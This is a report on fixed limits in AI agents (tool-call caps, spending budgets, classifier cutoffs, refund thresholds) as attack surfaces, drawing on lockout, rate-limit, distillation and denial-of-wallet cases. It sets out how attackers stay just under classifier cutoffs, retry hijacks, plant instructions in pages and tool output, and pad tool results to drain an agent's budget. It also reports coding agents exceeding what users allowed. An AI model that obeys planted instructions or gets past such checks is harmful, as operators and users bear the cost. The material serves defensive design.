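# Fixed safety limits and budgets in AI agents as an attack surface

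## What limits an agent runs under and how a limit can be turned against it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling outside software. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, search the web and make purchases, often without anyone approving each step. An agent can misread a request, run for hours or follow instructions that a stranger planted in a web page, so the people who deploy agents set fixed limits on them. Some limits may cap the money an agent spends, the steps it takes or the requests it sends per minute. Others may be thresholds, such as the score above which a filter blocks a message or the amount above which a person has to approve a payment.

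Most of these limits are plain numbers, and they work fairly well against accidents. They work less well against adversaries, who can plan around a number they know or guess. A fixed limit can be part of a system's attack surface, which is security engineers' term for the points where an adversary can act on the system.

### The agent loop and the host

Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the company's Claude models, describes a loop that fits most agents. The model receives the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and the history so far. Its output may contain tool calls, which are requests to outside software, such as a search, a payment or a shell command. The surrounding software runs those calls, adds the results to the history and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a response with no tool calls,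 and that response goes to the user. In Anthropic's example, an agent that fixes failing software tests needs four passes through the loop. It runs the tests in the first, reads the files in the second, edits a file and re-runs the tests in the third, and reports in the fourth. A large job can take dozens of tool calls.

The history keeps growing, and the model rereads it on every pass. Companies bill model use by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word or part of one, so a long tool result costs money on each later pass as well as the first.

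The model only produces output. *SkVM* (2026), a paper on moving agent skills between systems, describes the layer that does the rest. This layer holds the connection to the model, registers the tools, dispatches the calls and controls how much history the model receives. Developers usually call it a harness. This report calls it the host, and limits belong there. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of agents writing engineering simulations, the hosts limited each trial to 2,000,000 tokens, two hours and 200 steps. One host also capped cost at $75 per task.

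A limit written in the model's instructions is much weaker than one in the host's code, which runs regardless of what the model outputs. In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, Saboo and Dong (2026) present a demonstration agent that handles refunds and warn that telling the model never to refund more than the order total creates only a "soft constraint". An attacker may persuade the model to ignore the instruction, and the next version of the model may treat the same sentence differently.

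### A refund agent with four limits

In an invented example, a shop lets an agent answer complaints and issue refunds. The host allows 20 tool calls per task and stops the task once the model bill reaches $5. A small model called a classifier scores each incoming message from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles an attack, and blocks any message above a cutoff of 0.8. An escalation rule sends refunds over $100 to a member of staff.

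Few protections are easier to enforce than the cap on tool calls, because the host only has to count them. An ordinary refund might need five or six calls, so honest customers would rarely notice the cap, and it still ends a task that is stuck in a loop.

With the $5 budget per task, the shop knows before the month begins that a thousand tasks will cost at most about $5,000. The maximum is approximate because Anthropic's software compares spending with the cap after each response arrives, so a task can exceed the cap by the price of one response, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by reserving the highest possible price of a model call before the host sends it.

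The 0.8 cutoff turns a continuous score into a yes or no, and the same score always gets the same decision. Staff can also replay last month's messages to see what a cutoff of 0.7 would have blocked.

The $100 rule reserves staff time for larger amounts. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, describe a similar arrangement for a shopping agent. Software outside the model blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. They argue that such rules are predictable, that engineers can test and audit them, and that they cap the worst outcome even when the model has gone wrong. They also concede that a static rule does not account for context, so it will sometimes block legitimate actions and allow harmful ones that its writers did not foresee.

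### Who the adversary is

Two kinds of people could turn a limit against the agent. One is an outside user who writes to the agent, like any customer of the shop. The other never talks to the agent but controls something it reads, such as a web page, an email, a document or the output of a tool.

People in that second position rely on prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in the content to change what the agent does. (Many writers, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also use the term when a user types the malicious instructions directly.) For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it, as David C describes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. David C argues that a complete fix may never come, because a language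 model only predicts the next token in a run of text and has no built-in separation between instructions and data. The post therefore advises designers to rely on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

The evidence so far supports that advice. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports on a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Attackers succeeded against every model at least once, though far more often against some than others.

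Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter documents, database records and error messages but cannot edit the budget, the policy or the record of spending. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same assumption about users who can send prompts, files and links. Neither kind of attacker can tamper with the host, so both have to exploit the limits as the operator set them.

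### Three ways a limit fails

The simplest way to exploit a limit is to stay under it. A customer can make one or several false claims for $90 each without a member of staff reviewing them. The rule still works as intended, because the shop wrote it to have a person review each large refund, not to cap the total. Staying under the cutoff works too, since a message that scores 0.79 passes just as one that scores 0.02 does.

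An attacker can also trigger the limit on purpose. Suppose the agent looks up a parcel on a courier's page, and whoever controls the page fills it with errors that make the agent retry until its 20 calls run out. An honest customer then gets no refund. Chen and colleagues list repeated errors, oversized tool results and padding that stays in the history among the ways to exhaust an agent's budget. They add that such an attack can succeed even when the agent finishes its task, because the wasted money is itself the harm. This is usually called denial of wallet.

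The remaining failure occurs when a check doesn't cover all the material. If the shop's classifier scores the customer's message but not the attached receipt, instructions inside the receipt never get a score. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a real case in which a check meant to catch invented legal citations passed one. The check built its search pattern from the same reference list that it compared citations against, so it never examined a made-up case from a series of law reports that wasn't on the list. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj found 47 checks in their own catalogue that passed when the thing to be checked was absent, all in code that had already passed review and shipped.

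Step caps can fail in the same way. Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 public agent projects for loops that could keep making costly calls with no effective limit, and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. The common agent frameworks all offer a step cap, but developers may omit it, set it badly or attach it to code that the loop never runs. In one project, the loop continued for as long as the model kept requesting web searches, so only the model's own output could end it. The 47 projects are under 1% of the sample, but the true share is probably higher because the scanner reads source code and cannot detect an agent that keeps running without making progress.

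### Error rates

A cutoff can cause two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a check blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it lets through. Say the shop receives 9,900 honest messages and 100 attacks in a month. At a cutoff of 0.8, the classifier blocks 99 honest messages and misses 20 attacks, so the false positive rate is 1% and the false negative rate is 20%. If the shop lowers the cutoff to 0.6, the classifier misses only 5 attacks but blocks 495 honest messages, so both rates are 5%. Even at 0.8, more than half of the 179 blocked messages are honest, because honest messages far outnumber attacks.

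Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a check of this kind, a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's commands in place of the user. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower second stage to recheck the flagged actions cut that to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions let through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so a single case changes it by about two points. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the two stages together missed 5.7%.

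The 52 cases were also accidents, in which an agent trying to help did more than its user had allowed. An attacker can choose the cases and retry. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, tested five hijacking tasks on an agent running a 2024 Claude model. The attacks' average success rate was 57% with a single attempt and 80% with 25 attempts at each task. The model is old by now, but retrying raises the chance of success against any check whose outcome varies from one attempt to the next.

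### Four questions to ask of a limit

How exposed a limit is to attack depends on who can learn its value, who can affect the count, the scope over which the host counts, and what happens when the agent reaches the limit.

Attackers can often learn a limit easily. Vendors publish their defaults, and shops publish their refund rules. A customer whose $95 claim takes a minute and whose $120 claim takes two days can also infer that the limit is probably between those amounts. But probing leaves traces. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can be an early warning.

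A customer cannot change the limit of 20, but the customer's request and every page the agent reads affect how quickly the counter reaches it. A rule about amounts is vulnerable when the adversary supplies the figure it tests. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check self-attested when the party being judged provides the value tested, and they propose using a value that party cannot control. For the shop, that means taking the price from the order record instead of the complaint.

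The host applies each limit over a unit of counting, which can be a request, a session, an account, an organization or the whole service. Two limits on the same agent can use different units. In Anthropic's kit, a message that is still waiting when the agent hits its step limit starts a new step count, but the spending total carries over between messages. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, one agent wrote code and another tested it. They shared a single token budget but had 200 steps each, so together they could take 400.

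A limit can fail completely if it is counted for each stage instead of for the whole workflow. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider workflows in which a failed stage may send work back to an earlier stage and restore its attempts. If each stage has its own allowance of these repairs, two stages can send work back and forth for ever without either allowance running out. A single repair allowance for the whole workflow prevents this. With R repairs in total, the number of attempts cannot exceed (R + 1) times the sum of the stages' individual attempt limits. For example, three stages with four attempts each and two repairs in total can make at most 36 attempts.

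Systems also differ in what happens when an agent reaches a limit. Anthropic's kit returns an error and no final answer when the steps run out. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends handing the task to a person after repeated failures, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does so after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total. Some hosts let the agent recover and carry on. This helps honest users, but if recovery comes with a fresh budget, an adversary could cause interruptions to get one. Chen and colleagues reserve a fixed part of the total budget for recovery at the start, and no retry or restart can refill it.

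For the refund agent, the answers look like this:

| Limit | Who can learn it | Who can move its counter | Unit of counting | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tool calls | Anyone who can see the agent's steps | The customer, and whoever writes what the agent reads | One task | The task stops unfinished |
| $5 model budget | Staff, unless an error message reveals it | The same people | One task | The task stops unfinished |
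| Score of 0.8 | Roughly, anyone who sends enough messages | The sender, through the wording | One message | The host blocks the message |
| $100 refund | Any customer who compares waiting times | The customer, through the claim | One refund | A person decides |

### Failing open and failing closed

Sometimes a check returns no result because the classifier times out or the service that runs it is down. The host then either lets the action through, which is called failing open, or blocks it, which is called failing closed. MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the fault more broadly, as a design that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than necessary.

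Neither choice is safe in every case. If the shop's host fails open, anyone who can make the classifier time out can get past it, and if it fails closed, the same person can block everyone's refunds. For refunds, failing closed is usually the better risk, because a late refund does less harm than money paid to a thief, which is rarely recovered. The host can also pass the case to a person, if one is available. Anthropic has Claude Code shut down when it would need to ask the user something but no user is present.

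It can also be hard to tell whether a check is broken or the agent's work is bad, for example when the check cannot read a file. Bhardwaj and colleagues have the operator declare before the run which files the agent is responsible for. If one of those files is missing or unreadable, it counts as the agent's failure. If it counted as a broken check instead, an agent could pass by deleting the files it was supposed to hand in.

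## Rate limits and account lockouts, from password logins to model accounts

Attackers learned to stay under login limits, and to trigger them on purpose, long before anyone built an AI agent. A login page has to allow some wrong passwords because honest users forget and mistype, but it can't allow many because software can try thousands a minute. Most systems therefore use lockouts, which suspend an account after a set number of failures, either for some minutes or until an administrator restores it.

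### Locking out somebody else

Anyone who knows only a user name can lock out the account's owner by repeatedly entering wrong passwords. MITRE's *CWE-645*, from the same catalogue of software weaknesses that covers failing open, classifies a lockout that outsiders can trigger too easily as a design fault and rates the likelihood of exploitation as high.

MITRE's example is eBay, which showed every visitor the user name of the highest bidder. In the last minutes of an auction, a rival could enter three wrong passwords under that name, and eBay would temporarily lock the account. The rival could then place a higher bid, and even a short lockout would keep the victim from responding before the auction ended.

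MITRE's *CAPEC-2*, an entry in a companion catalogue of attack patterns, rates the required skill at the lowest level, with no programming or even computer knowledge needed. The attacker has to reach the login page, know a user name and find out what triggers the lockout. MITRE advises designers to consider how their security features might be "made to turn on themselves".

The fault still turns up in current products. *Mitsubishi Electric MELSEC iQ-F Series*, a July 2025 advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes it in a line of small industrial computers that control factory machinery. Anyone who could reach one over a network could lock out its legitimate users by repeatedly entering wrong passwords. The lockout lasted until a set time had passed or someone reset the device. The flaw affected every version of dozens of models. It scored 5.3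 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 6.9 on a newer one. The scores are moderate because the flaw does not let an attacker read or change anything on the device. CISA knew of no attacks that used it.

Mitsubishi said it had no plans to release a fix. The company told customers to put the devices behind a firewall or on a private network and to use the built-in filter that rejects connections from untrusted addresses. These measures reduce the number of people who can trigger the lockout but don't change how it works.

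GCVE's *Overly Restrictive Account Lockout Mechanism*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 17 records of this weakness, including two Dell products in 2026. In October 2026 the developers of Payload, software for managing website content, fixed a form of this weakness that let anyone who knew a user's email address keep that user from signing in. A successful password reset now clears the lockout, but a stranger can presumably trigger it again, and the owner would then need another reset. Payload also added a minimum gap between reset emails, 15 seconds by default, which limits how fast someone could flood the owner's inbox through the recovery form.

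Agents hold accounts too. If the shop's refund agent signs in to a payment service with a user name and password, a stranger who locks that account stops every refund at once. (A model that refuses to continue because of text somebody else planted leaves its user in much the same position.)

### Guessing without reaching the limit

Most lockouts count failures for each account separately, so an attacker can avoid them by trying one common password on every account instead of many passwords on one, a technique called password spraying. In a company with 10,000 accounts and a lockout after five failures, the attacker can make 10,000 guesses this way, and no account has more than one failure. If one employee in a thousand chose that password, the attacker gets into ten accounts.

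MITRE's *Brute Force* (2020), an entry in a catalogue of techniques from real intrusions, links 17 groups, campaigns and tools to password spraying. Some attackers slow down to avoid notice. APT28, a hacking group that the US and UK governments tie to Russian military intelligence, made about four attempts an hour on each account over days or weeks. The Quad7 campaign made a single attempt in 24 hours. OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, part of a widely used standard for web applications, allows up to 100 failures an hour on one account, 25 times APT28's pace.

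A stricter lockout makes it easier for an attacker to shut employees out of their accounts. If the company locked accounts after a single failure, the attacker would get only one guess per account, but one round of guesses would lock out all 10,000 employees. MITRE warns that too strict a policy can make a system unusable for this reason.

The pattern is much easier to find across accounts than within one. MITRE suggests looking for many failures on different accounts that share the same or a similar password within a set period, and for one network address that tries many user names. But to compare wrong passwords, a company has to keep some record of them, which would be useful to a thief because a wrong password is often one letter away from the right one. A campaign as slow as Quad7 may also fall outside the period. Detectors that add up evidence over weeks can catch slower attacks, but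 they also count more honest mistakes.

Other defences make each guess less useful. OWASP's list of controls includes blocking the most common breached passwords, which are the ones a sprayer would try. MITRE recommends multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a correct password guess is not enough to open the account.

### How many failures to allow

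*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), allows federal systems at most 100 consecutive failed logins with one authenticator on one account. Agencies can choose a lower limit. An authenticator is whatever the user logs in with, such as a password or a device that generates codes. At the limit, the system must disable that authenticator, and the user must register it with the account again before using it.

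NIST explains the limit of 100 failed attempts as a balance between the chance of a lucky guess and the trouble of recovering an account. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so 100 guesses have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. An agency that allowed only 10 failures would cut the chance to 1 in 100,000, but a stranger could then disable the authenticator with 10 wrong guesses instead of 100.

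The one-in-10,000 chance applies to a single account. Suppose a six-digit code were the only protection on each of 10,000 accounts, and an attacker made 100 guesses at each one without exceeding any account's limit. On average one guess would succeed, and the chance of at least one success would be about 63%.

NIST also recommends resetting the count of failed attempts after a successful login. Without a reset, even a careful user would eventually reach 100 through typing mistakes. But the reset also erases evidence of a slow attack on anyone who logs in every day.

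NIST sets a lower limit, at most 10 consecutive failures, for a PIN that unlocks a key stored on the user's own device. Only someone with access to the device can enter a wrong PIN, so the stricter limit does little to help a remote attacker lock the user out.

The length of the secret matters even more. NIST requires cryptographic keys to have a strength of at least 112 bits, which means roughly 5 × 10³³ possibilities. Nobody can find such a key by guessing at a login page, whether the limit is 100 failures or a million. Software can store a long random key, so a service that accepts only such keys from agents has little reason to lock their accounts after a few failures. Without that lockout, strangers can't shut the agents out by entering wrong keys. The service still has to guard against stolen keys, which counting failed logins would not reveal.

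### What each remedy costs

MITRE and NIST both suggest making people wait longer after each failed login, and NIST gives a range from 30 seconds to an hour. If the wait starts at 30 seconds and doubles until it reaches an hour, an attacker would need almost four days to use up 100 attempts, instead of a few minutes, which gives the company time to notice. The delay helps the owner less. If it applies to everyone who tries the account, the owner may have to wait up to an hour to log in during those four days. MITRE's version also ends in a complete lockout, so a patient attacker can eventually lock the owner out.

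A lockout that ends automatically limits the harm. CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, which reproduces a NIST requirement on failed logins, notes that automatic lockouts are mostly temporary because of the potential for denial of service. Temporary lockouts also save calls to the help desk, but they give someone guessing passwords a new set of attempts each time the lockout ends. The eBay case shows that even a temporary lockout can do all the damage an attacker wants if it happens at the right moment.

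MITRE also suggests considering the network address as well as the user name. The system could then block an attacker's address from an account while the owner logs in from another address. But an attacker with many addresses gets a new allowance at each. If the limit is five failures for each pair of address and account, someone with 1,000 addresses can make 5,000 guesses at one account. *Why You Need Account-Based Rate Limits*, a blog post by the security company Casco, describes an attack that used 91.3 million addresses for 107.9 million login attempts, fewer than 1.2 attempts per address. A service can add a limit for the account across all addresses, but then strangers can use it up and lock out the owner again. Counting by address also causes problems when a whole office or university shares one, because one person's failures can count against everyone there.

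MITRE suggests that, instead of locking the account, the system could give the user's computer a puzzle that takes some computation to solve. This adds very little work to a single login but a lot to a million. The puzzles slow down people with old phones the most, and attackers who have taken over other people's computers don't pay for the electricity. NIST suggests a test that detects bots, which annoys people and may block legitimate agents because they are bots too.

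NIST's last suggestion is to judge each login attempt by its context, such as location, timing and browser details. A stranger's failed attempts then have less effect on an owner who logs in from the usual place. But the company has to collect and keep data about its users' habits, and legitimate users look suspicious when they travel or buy a new laptop.

### The token bucket

Repeated failures trigger a lockout, but someone who misuses an AI service may never fail at anything. The service can instead limit all requests, commonly with a token bucket. The tokens in the bucket are permits to make a request, not the tokens of text that models read and write.

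Each account has a bucket that holds at most b permits. Each request uses one permit, and the system adds permits at a steady rate of r per minute until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, the system delays or rejects further requests. The size of the bucket, called the burst, lets a user who has been idle make several requests at once. The refill rate limits the average rate of requests over longer periods.

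An account starts with at most b permits and gains at most rt more in t minutes, so it can make at most b + rt requests in that time. If a person has m accounts, each with its own bucket, the maximum is m(b + rt).

A rate limit with a burst of 20 requests and a refill of 10 per minute allows one account at most 20 + 10 × 60 = 620 requests in an hour, and 1,000 accounts 620,000. The company could halve the burst and the refill, which would halve the total but slow down every honest customer, and a person with 2,000 accounts could still make 620,000 requests. To hold 1,000 accounts to the 620 requests it intended for one person, the company would have to allow each account less than one request an hour, which no customer would pay for.

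The limit on each account does help against adversaries, because anyone who wants a large total usage needs many accounts. The protection depends on how hard accounts are to get. The limit is little more than an inconvenience if anyone can open an account with a new email address, but it is a real obstacle if each account needs a verified company and a separate payment card. That verification also slows down honest customers.

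### Thousands of accounts at one AI company

AI companies have found customers who spread their requests in this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns to copy abilities of its Claude models through distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic does not allow competitors to distill Claude, and it does not sell access to Claude in China. It attributed the campaigns to three Chinese AI companies, which it says generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

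| Company | Exchanges | What led Anthropic to it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronized traffic and shared payment methods; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

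The average is just under 700 exchanges per account. With the burst of 20 and refill of 10 per minute from the example above, an account could reach 700 in 68 minutes. A rate limit low enough to stop the average account would have stopped ordinary customers first. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which implies a higher average of at least 3,400 exchanges per account. A limit on each account's total might therefore have caught more of that campaign than of the others.

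Many of the accounts belonged to commercial proxy services, which Anthropic describes as reselling access to Claude and other models through large networks of accounts, both on Anthropic's own service and on other companies' cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The network also mixed the distillation requests with unrelated requests from other customers, so even a careful look at one account might show mostly ordinary use.

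Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. Accounts that supposedly belonged to different people sent requests in identical patterns, at coordinated times, and paid in the same way. Anthropic also compared network addresses and the technical data attached to requests, and in some cases other companies had noticed the same actors on their platforms. It looked at the content of the requests too. One request for a detailed data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it, from hundreds of accounts and all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is collecting training data.

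This counts requests by groups of accounts that act together, rather than by single accounts. Deciding which accounts form a group is harder than counting requests. A university could be mistaken for a coordinated campaign if it opened hundreds of accounts for its students, paid for them all with one card and set the same exercise for everyone on a Monday morning. The decision also takes time. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

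After the discovery, Anthropic built more tools to detect coordinated accounts and shared technical details with other AI companies and cloud providers. It also tightened the checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which the campaigns had used most often. The stricter checks should make fraudulent accounts more expensive, but they also burden the students and small companies those accounts are meant for.

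Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports further distillation campaigns. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys among the methods. Some of the labs also sent their customers' questions to Claude and passed off the answers as their own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. Questions from real customers are varied, so a search for repetitive requests would probably miss many of them.

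In October 2026 Anthropic reported a defence that depends less on counting. Early evidence in its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, the text a model produces as it works out an answer. That text is valuable for training because it shows how to reach the answer as well as the answer itself.

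A person with m accounts can still send m(b + rt) requests, but the responses contain less that is worth copying. The restriction applies to every response, so it works on the first request from a new account, before Anthropic has any pattern to detect. It can still wrongly block honest users. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, puts the false positive rate below 0.1%. If that is a share of requests, the safeguards could block fewer than 1,000 of every million harmless ones.

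### Resold access

Resellers also serve people who want to break into computers. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post on attacks by AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that attackers' costs have fallen largely because hacking software for agents is widely available and works with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is the interface through which one program uses another, in this case a model.)

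A reseller weakens most of the limits an AI company can set on a customer. The company sees the reseller's accounts but not the people behind them. If it suspends one account, the reseller can send the same person's requests through another. Many people may also share one account, so the company can infer little from a warning sign in one request about who sent the next. Suspending a shared account also cuts off everyone else using it, including people who may not have known the access was illicit.

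Even with better detection, AI companies cannot enforce limits on every copy of the open models that the NCSC mentioned. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own or rented computers, where the model's developer has no account to suspend and no requests to count. An AI company's limits can make its own models harder to misuse, but organizations that expect attacks also need limits on the login pages and services that an attacker's agent would try to use. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses in the attacks it had seen were new.

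### One quota for many users

A company could respond to people opening many accounts by setting a single limit on total use across all accounts. Opening more accounts would not raise that limit, but everyone would share it, so one person could use it up.

Suppose the shop's contract with its model provider allows 60 model requests a minute across all conversations. A typical complaint takes six requests, so the shop can handle ten complaints a minute. Someone who keeps ten chats open and sends a new complaint in each one every minute uses the whole allowance, and honest customers get an error or no reply. Each task stays well under its cap of 20 tool calls and its $5 budget, and the classifier doesn't flag the messages.

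A colleague who runs a large batch of product descriptions through the same company account would have the same effect on the refund agent without meaning any harm.

The obvious fix is to give each customer a smaller limit within the shared one. If that limit is six requests a minute, one customer can use only a tenth of the total, but ten customers, or one person with ten email addresses, can still use all of it. If the shop lowered the limit to one request a minute, an attacker would need 60 addresses to fill the quota, but a complaint from an honest customer would take about six minutes instead of one.

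Reserving part of the quota works better if it is for people whom an attacker cannot easily imitate. The shop could hold 40 of the 60 requests for customers whose login and order number match a recent purchase. Strangers could then exhaust only the remaining 20, and an attacker would have to buy something for each account used to fill the reserved part. When few customers complain and many people have questions before they buy, the reserved requests would go unused while those people wait. The shop can lend out the unused requests and take them back as soon as a customer with an order turns up, which is practical because a single model request usually finishes quickly.

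Giving each job its own quota also helps. If the product descriptions run under their own limit, they can't stop refunds, although the shop then has more limits to set and may pay for capacity it rarely uses. A stolen access key can cause the same problem because the thief's requests count against the owner's limits. The owner's agents may start to fail before the owner sees a bill.

Systems that look separate can also share a limit. GCVE's list includes a 2025 flaw in Mattermost, a chat program for companies. Mattermost can check passwords against the central directory where many companies keep their employees' accounts. The affected versions did not lock out users of these accounts after repeated failures, so an attacker could keep entering wrong passwords until the directory locked the account. The employee would then lose access to anything else that relied on the directory.

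The Mattermost developers fixed the flaw in later versions. The general remedy is to put a lower limit in front of the shared one. If the directory locks an account after ten failures, for example, the chat program can stop passing on attempts after five. An attacker can still lock an employee out of the chat program, but the employee's email and other tools keep working. A host can do the same for an agent's tools. If a courier suspends the shop's account after 1,000 lookups in an hour, the host can stop any one customer's conversation after 20 lookups.

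## How outsiders use up an agent's budget

Someone who fills the shop's quota with complaints has to send each one. A person who controls a tool or web page the agent uses may need far less effort, because the agent makes the extra model calls itself and the shop pays for them. Both are forms of denial of wallet, which means running up a victim's metered bill until the money or budget runs out.

### From cloud functions to agents

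The term comes from serverless computing, in which a company uploads small programs called functions and a cloud provider runs them whenever a request arrives. The company pays for the time each function runs, and the provider adds capacity automatically when requests increase. A flood of fake requests that would crash an ordinary website might not slow a serverless one, but the owner would pay for every request.

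Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021) published the first academic analysis of the problem in *Denial of Wallet*. They point out that a program sending a modest number of fake requests over several months can pass for real customers while adding to the bill. They suggest that a company might do this to a competing startup. The startup would pay for the fake requests, and might even borrow money to expand because of them, before they stopped.

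Limits on running time and the number of requests keep the bill down, but Kelly and colleagues warn that they turn the attack back into denial of service, because real customers can't use the service once the attacker has used up the allowance. *Detection of Compromised Functions in a Serverless Cloud Environment* (2024) defines the target as the budget an administrator has set aside for computing, which covers both outcomes. The victim may get a higher bill, run out of budget or go bankrupt.

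The shop faces the same choice. Suppose an ordinary refund costs 10 cents in model use. With a $5 budget per task, an attacker can raise the cost of a task fiftyfold before the host stops it, and the customer then gets no refund. Without the budget, the customer might eventually get the refund, but the cost could exceed $5. Lowering the budget to 50 cents would cut the shop's maximum loss on a thousand tasks from about $5,000 to about $500. But an attacker could then stop a task by using up a tenth as much of the shop's money, and some long but honest complaints would exceed the budget with no attacker involved.

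Research on denial of wallet in serverless systems is still fairly limited. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) found 30 distinct records in a March 2025 search. The idea has also spread to language models. OWASP, which used the term "denial of wallet" early on in a report about serverless risks, put "unbounded consumption" on its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on these models. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches that entry to two older web problems, resource exhaustion and economic denial of service.

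Agents add something new because they decide for themselves how many calls a task needs, based partly on text from outsiders. In a serverless attack, the attacker has to trigger each function.

### Paying for the same text again

Much of the cost comes from the agent's growing history, because the provider charges for each tool result again at every later model call. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for this. Let P be the number of tokens in the starting prompt and T the average number in a tool result. The first model call reads P tokens, the second reads P + T, the third reads P + 2T, and so on. Over N calls, the total input is

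N·P + N(N−1)/2·T

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. With a starting prompt of 1,000 tokens and an average result of 700, ten calls use 10,000 + 45 × 700 = 41,500 input tokens. Twenty calls use 20,000 + 190 × 700 = 153,000, so doubling the calls uses about 3.7 times as many tokens. If a provider charged $3 per million input tokens, the bill would rise from about 12 cents to about 46 cents.

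A cap on calls therefore controls cost only loosely. The shop's agent can make at most 20 tool calls, but the cap doesn't limit the length of the results. If the results averaged 7,000 tokens instead of 700, 20 model calls would use 1.35 million input tokens and cost about $4.05, which is still within the $5 budget.

The simplified formula leaves out the model's own output, which often costs more per token than input, and caching discounts, which providers give for text they have recently processed. It also doesn't apply to hosts that shorten or delete old results.

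Zhang and colleagues tested the basic mechanism in eight short sessions in which an agent looked up a document. In one test, they added 400 tokens of useless text to only the first tool result. Each of the next three model calls had 404 to 407 more input tokens than in a comparable session without it. When every result contained extra text, the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. These counts come from single sessions, but they are very close to what the formula predicts. The agent found the right document all eight times, so a user who checked only the answer would not have noticed the extra tokens.

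Legitimate work uses up an agent's budget in the same way. A coding agent rereads error messages and files because it can't fix a problem that is no longer in its history. Zhang and colleagues gave agents 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, using models from two providers. When the host deleted those results, the agents completed 2 of the 12 tasks with each provider, compared with at least 10 when the host kept everything. A growing history is therefore poor evidence of an attack, and deleting it would break many of the tasks people want agents to do.

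### What a ratio of 14,293 means

The main experiment in *Persistent Billable State* consisted of 243 runs on six families of models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama. Some runs had no attack, for comparison. In five of the six kinds of attack, the attacker controlled only the output of one tool that the operator had already connected to the agent. In the sixth, the attacker controlled several tools and their descriptions. The attacker never had the victim's password or access to the host.

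In the most extreme run, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. This ratio compares a session with its own first call, not with a session without an attack, so it doesn't measure how much the attack added. Any long task has a high ratio, even without an attacker. The 20-call example above starts with 1,000 tokens and uses 153,000 in total, which gives a ratio of 153.

The honest runs had high ratios too. Their median was between about 24 and 55 in five of the model families, and the highest honest ratio was 209. The worst attack's ratio was still about 68 times that.

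The ratio also depends heavily on the length of the starting prompt. If the 20-call example began with 10,000 tokens of instructions instead of 1,000, it would use 333,000 tokens in total. The ratio would fall from 153 to 33, even though total input more than doubled.

Zhang and colleagues could calculate costs at list prices for 69 attack sessions and nine benign ones from a set of 256 runs. Of the attack sessions, 51 cost more than $0.10, the threshold for one of the team's spending limits. The median attack session cost about $0.72, and the most expensive cost $3.40. The most expensive benign session cost $0.025.

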